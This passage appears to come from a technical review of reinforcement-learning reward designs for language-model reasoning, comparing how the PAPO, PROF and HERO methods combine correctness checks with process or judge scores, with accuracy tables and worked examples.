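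The experiments covered five models and six benchmarks, with three seeds each. PAPO beat the same training without the reasoning term in 28 of 30 comparisons. The figures below are for Qwen2.5-7B on OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems.

| Training reward | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Outcome only | 46.3% |
| Outcome multiplied by reasoning score | 46.7% |
| PAPO, normalised over all answers, with wrong ones scored 0 | 49.6% |
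| PAPO at a weight of 0.5 | about 48% |
| PAPO | 51.3% |
| PAPO with a 120-billion-parameter judge and a five-level scale | 54.7% |

Outcome-only training peaked at step 750 and had fallen to 43.0% by step 1,090. Late in training, 69% of its samples had an advantage of zero, compared with about 44% under PAPO, which can still rank the answers when all of them are right.

But that ranking can't explain why PAPO beat the product of the two rewards. When every answer is right, the product equals the reasoning score, so both methods give identical advantages. If the 4.6-point gap is real, it must come from groups with both right and wrong answers. In the four-solution example, the advantages of the two right solutions differ by 2 under PAPO, compared with 1.35 under the product.

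The table also lacks the most direct test of the gate, a run that combines the outcome with a judge's scores for wrong answers. Even the variant normalised over all answers gives wrong ones a score of 0.

Other controls show that the content of the scores matters. When Tan and colleagues gave correct answers random scores instead of the judge's, accuracy ended at 37.4% or 38.5%, depending on the number of score levels. When they rewarded correct answers for length, accuracy rose to 47.0% and then fell to 40.5%. PAPO finished at 49.7% in the matching run.

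The judge agreed with the majority of three human annotators on 94.6% of 332 right answers. But those answers came from the base model, so the figure is weaker evidence of how well the judge handles text from a model that has trained against it.

PAPO can also penalize right answers heavily. Suppose six of eight answers are right, and the judge scores five of them 1 and the sixth 0. The sixth gets an advantage of −1.66, barely better than the −1.73 for a wrong answer. If 12 of 16 answers are right and the judge scores only one of those 12 as 0, that answer gets −2.74, so training discourages it more than the wrong answers. A weight of 1 may therefore be too large for groups of 16 even if it suits groups of eight.

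### Filtering instead of rewarding

*Beyond Correctness* (Ye, Yu and colleagues, 2025) keeps the reasoning score out of the reward. Its method, PROF, samples more solutions than it will train on and ranks the right and wrong ones separately by their average step score from a process reward model. It keeps the highest-scoring right solutions and, depending on the version, either the lowest-scoring wrong ones or a random selection of wrong ones. GRPO then trains on the remaining solutions with outcome rewards alone, so there is no weight ω to choose.

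If PROF kept two of the four solutions in the example and filtered both correct and incorrect ones, it would keep the correct solution scored 0.90 and the incorrect one scored 0.20, giving them advantages of 1 and −1. The fluent wrong solution would have no effect on training. This would avoid discouraging any sound steps in that solution, but the model also wouldn't learn that the solution's answer was wrong.

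Correct and wrong solutions have to be ranked separately because wrong solutions often contain many correct steps, which raise their average score. When Ye, Yu and colleagues ranked all solutions together, the filter removed too many wrong ones, and this version performed worst of those they compared. The table shows average accuracy on five mathematics tests.

| Model | GRPO | Step scores added to the reward | PROF, right answers filtered | PROF, both filtered |
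|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 37.2% | 35.3% | 40.2% | 39.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 49.9% | 47.3% | 50.6% | 51.7% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 23.6% | 15.7% | 25.4% | 22.7% |

Adding the same scores to the reward, with a weight of 0.8 taken from another paper, lowered accuracy on all three models. Filtering both kinds of answer also failed on the Llama model, possibly because the process reward model comes from the Qwen family and scores Llama's wrong answers less reliably.

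The filter is fairly crude. In a sample from the 7-billion-parameter model before training, Claude found flawed reasoning in 26% of correct answers. Discarding the lower-scoring half of the correct answers removed 66% of those with flawed reasoning, whereas discarding half at random would remove about 50%. After training, 6% of PROF's correct answers had flawed reasoning, compared with 8% for GRPO.

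PROF generates solutions that it then throws away, but it was still almost two points ahead of GRPO at roughly equal compute.

### HERO: bands set by a verifier

*Hybrid Reinforcement* (Tao, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025) lets wrong answers earn some dense reward but limits how much. Its method, HERO, uses a rule-based verifier to mark each answer right or wrong and a 7-billion-parameter reward model to score the whole response. HERO then rescales the scores to between −0.05 and 0.05 for wrong answers and between 0.95 and 1.05 for right ones. These ranges are twice as wide when some training problems have answers that are hard to verify.

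The four solutions get rewards of 1.05, 0.95, 0.05 and −0.05, and advantages of 1.09, 0.90, −0.90 and −1.09. With the narrow bands and eight samples, a wrong answer can't get a positive advantage if the group also contains a right one.

Some of the rejected answers are right, which is one reason to grade them. On 750 answers to hard-to-verify problems, the best rule-based verifier accepted none of the wrong answers but only 68.4% of the right ones. With a lenient cutoff, the reward model accepted 91.7% of the right answers, but about a third of the answers it accepted were wrong.

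HERO also gives more weight to prompts on which the reward model's scores vary widely, using a factor between 0.4 and 3. The paper's formula multiplies every reward in a group by this factor, but the factor would then cancel when GRPO divides by the standard deviation. It has an effect only if the program applies it to the advantages, as the paper's term "advantage reweighting" suggests. Adding the factor raised accuracy from 60.8% to 62.0% on easy-to-verify tests and from 69.4% to 73.2% on a hard-to-verify test, though the latter has 250 problems, so its gain could be due to chance.

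Tao, Kulikov and colleagues compared HERO with each of its two reward sources used alone. The scores below are averages for Qwen3-4B, trained on 2,000 problems.

| Training problems | Test problems | Reward model only | Verifier only | HERO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to verify | Easy to verify | 56.4% | 58.3% | 62.0% |
| Easy to verify | Hard to verify | 54.6% | 57.1% | 66.3% |
| Hard to verify | Easy to verify | 55.1% | 47.4% | 56.8% |
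| Hard to verify | Hard to verify | 53.7% | 54.2% | 56.5% |
| Mixed | Easy to verify | 55.1% | 56.1% | 58.8% |
| Mixed | Hard to verify | 54.0% | 58.9% | 64.1% |

HERO also led all six comparisons on an 8-billion-parameter model, by 2.0 to 5.6 points over the better baseline.

### How far the form can replace the weight

The HERO experiments include the most direct comparison between changing how the two rewards are combined and changing their weights. Mixing the rewards with 10%, 50% or 90% of the weight on the verifier gave 57.6%, 58.7% and 55.9% on easy-to-verify tests. The best mixture scored only 0.4 points higher than training on the verifier alone, which gave 58.3%. HERO's bands without the prompt factor gave 60.8%. On the hard-to-verify test of 250 problems, the three mixtures scored between 60.2% and 61.4%, while the bands scored 69.4%.

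However, the three weights may not have covered small dense rewards. The reward model's raw scores can differ by several points, since the cutoffs tested for accepting an answer ranged from 1 to 7. Unless the mixture rescaled these scores, the dense reward could be comparable in size to the verifier's reward of 0 or 1, even with 10% of the weight.

The ungated rewards in the programming and PROF experiments also had large weights, 1 and 0.8 respectively. None of these studies compares a gated reward with an ungated one weighted below 1/7, and small ungated terms can work. In Li and colleagues' visual reasoning experiments, penalties with weights of 0.1 helped even though they applied whether or not the answer was right.

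The weight of the reasoning reward still matters when the reward is gated. Halving the weight in PAPO erased about three of the five points the method had gained on OlympiadBench. The evidence supports gating the reward over giving it a large weight without a gate, but it doesn't show that the form of the reward matters more than its weight in general.

### When every answer fails

A strict gate provides no dense signal when every sampled answer is wrong, which is when one would be most useful. PAPO's reasoning term has no effect unless at least two sampled answers are correct. The table shows how often a group of eight meets this condition.

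| Success rate | At least two right answers |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0.3% |
| 5% | 5.7% |
| 20% | 49.7% |
| 50% | 96.5% |

PAPO's reasoning term is therefore nearly absent on hard prompts and most active on easy ones. During training, the share of groups where it was active rose from about 30% to 70%. Tan and colleagues also removed problems that a reference model never solved, so their results are little evidence about prompts where the model always fails.

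HERO provides a signal in these groups, but its narrow bands no longer limit the signal's size. If all four solutions in the example had been wrong, their rewards would have stayed between −0.05 and 0.05, but GRPO's division by the standard deviation would have stretched them to advantages of 0.90, −0.66, 1.05 and −1.29. Training would then have reinforced the fluent wrong solution at full strength. PAPO would have given all four an advantage of zero.

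Grading the failed answers appears to help HERO. It raised accuracy from 59.4% to 61.4% on easy-to-verify tests and from 62.2% to 68.4% on hard-to-verify ones, and Tao, Kulikov and colleagues found it more useful than grading the answers the verifier accepted. But the verifier had probably rejected some right answers, so these gains don't show that the reward model can guide a policy on problems the policy never solves.

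The reward model usually ranks right answers above wrong ones. In half of the groups that mixed right and wrong answers, a randomly chosen right answer outscored a randomly chosen wrong one at least 92% of the time. This doesn't measure how well the reward model ranks wrong answers against each other. When its score was the only reward and the training problems were hard to verify, accuracy on a standard mathematics test fell from about 75% at step 50 to below 20% at step 100. HERO's results show no such collapse, perhaps because the mixed groups keep training tied to correctness. Problems that the model being trained almost always fails would produce few mixed groups.

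ParaAgent makes only the plan reward depend on a correct final answer. Even when the answer is wrong, the agent earns credit for finding and successfully calling tools on a reference list. This credit is harder to earn with persuasive text than a judge's score is, because a program checks the tools against the list. For search, TRACE's measure of the known answer's likelihood could provide similar credit.
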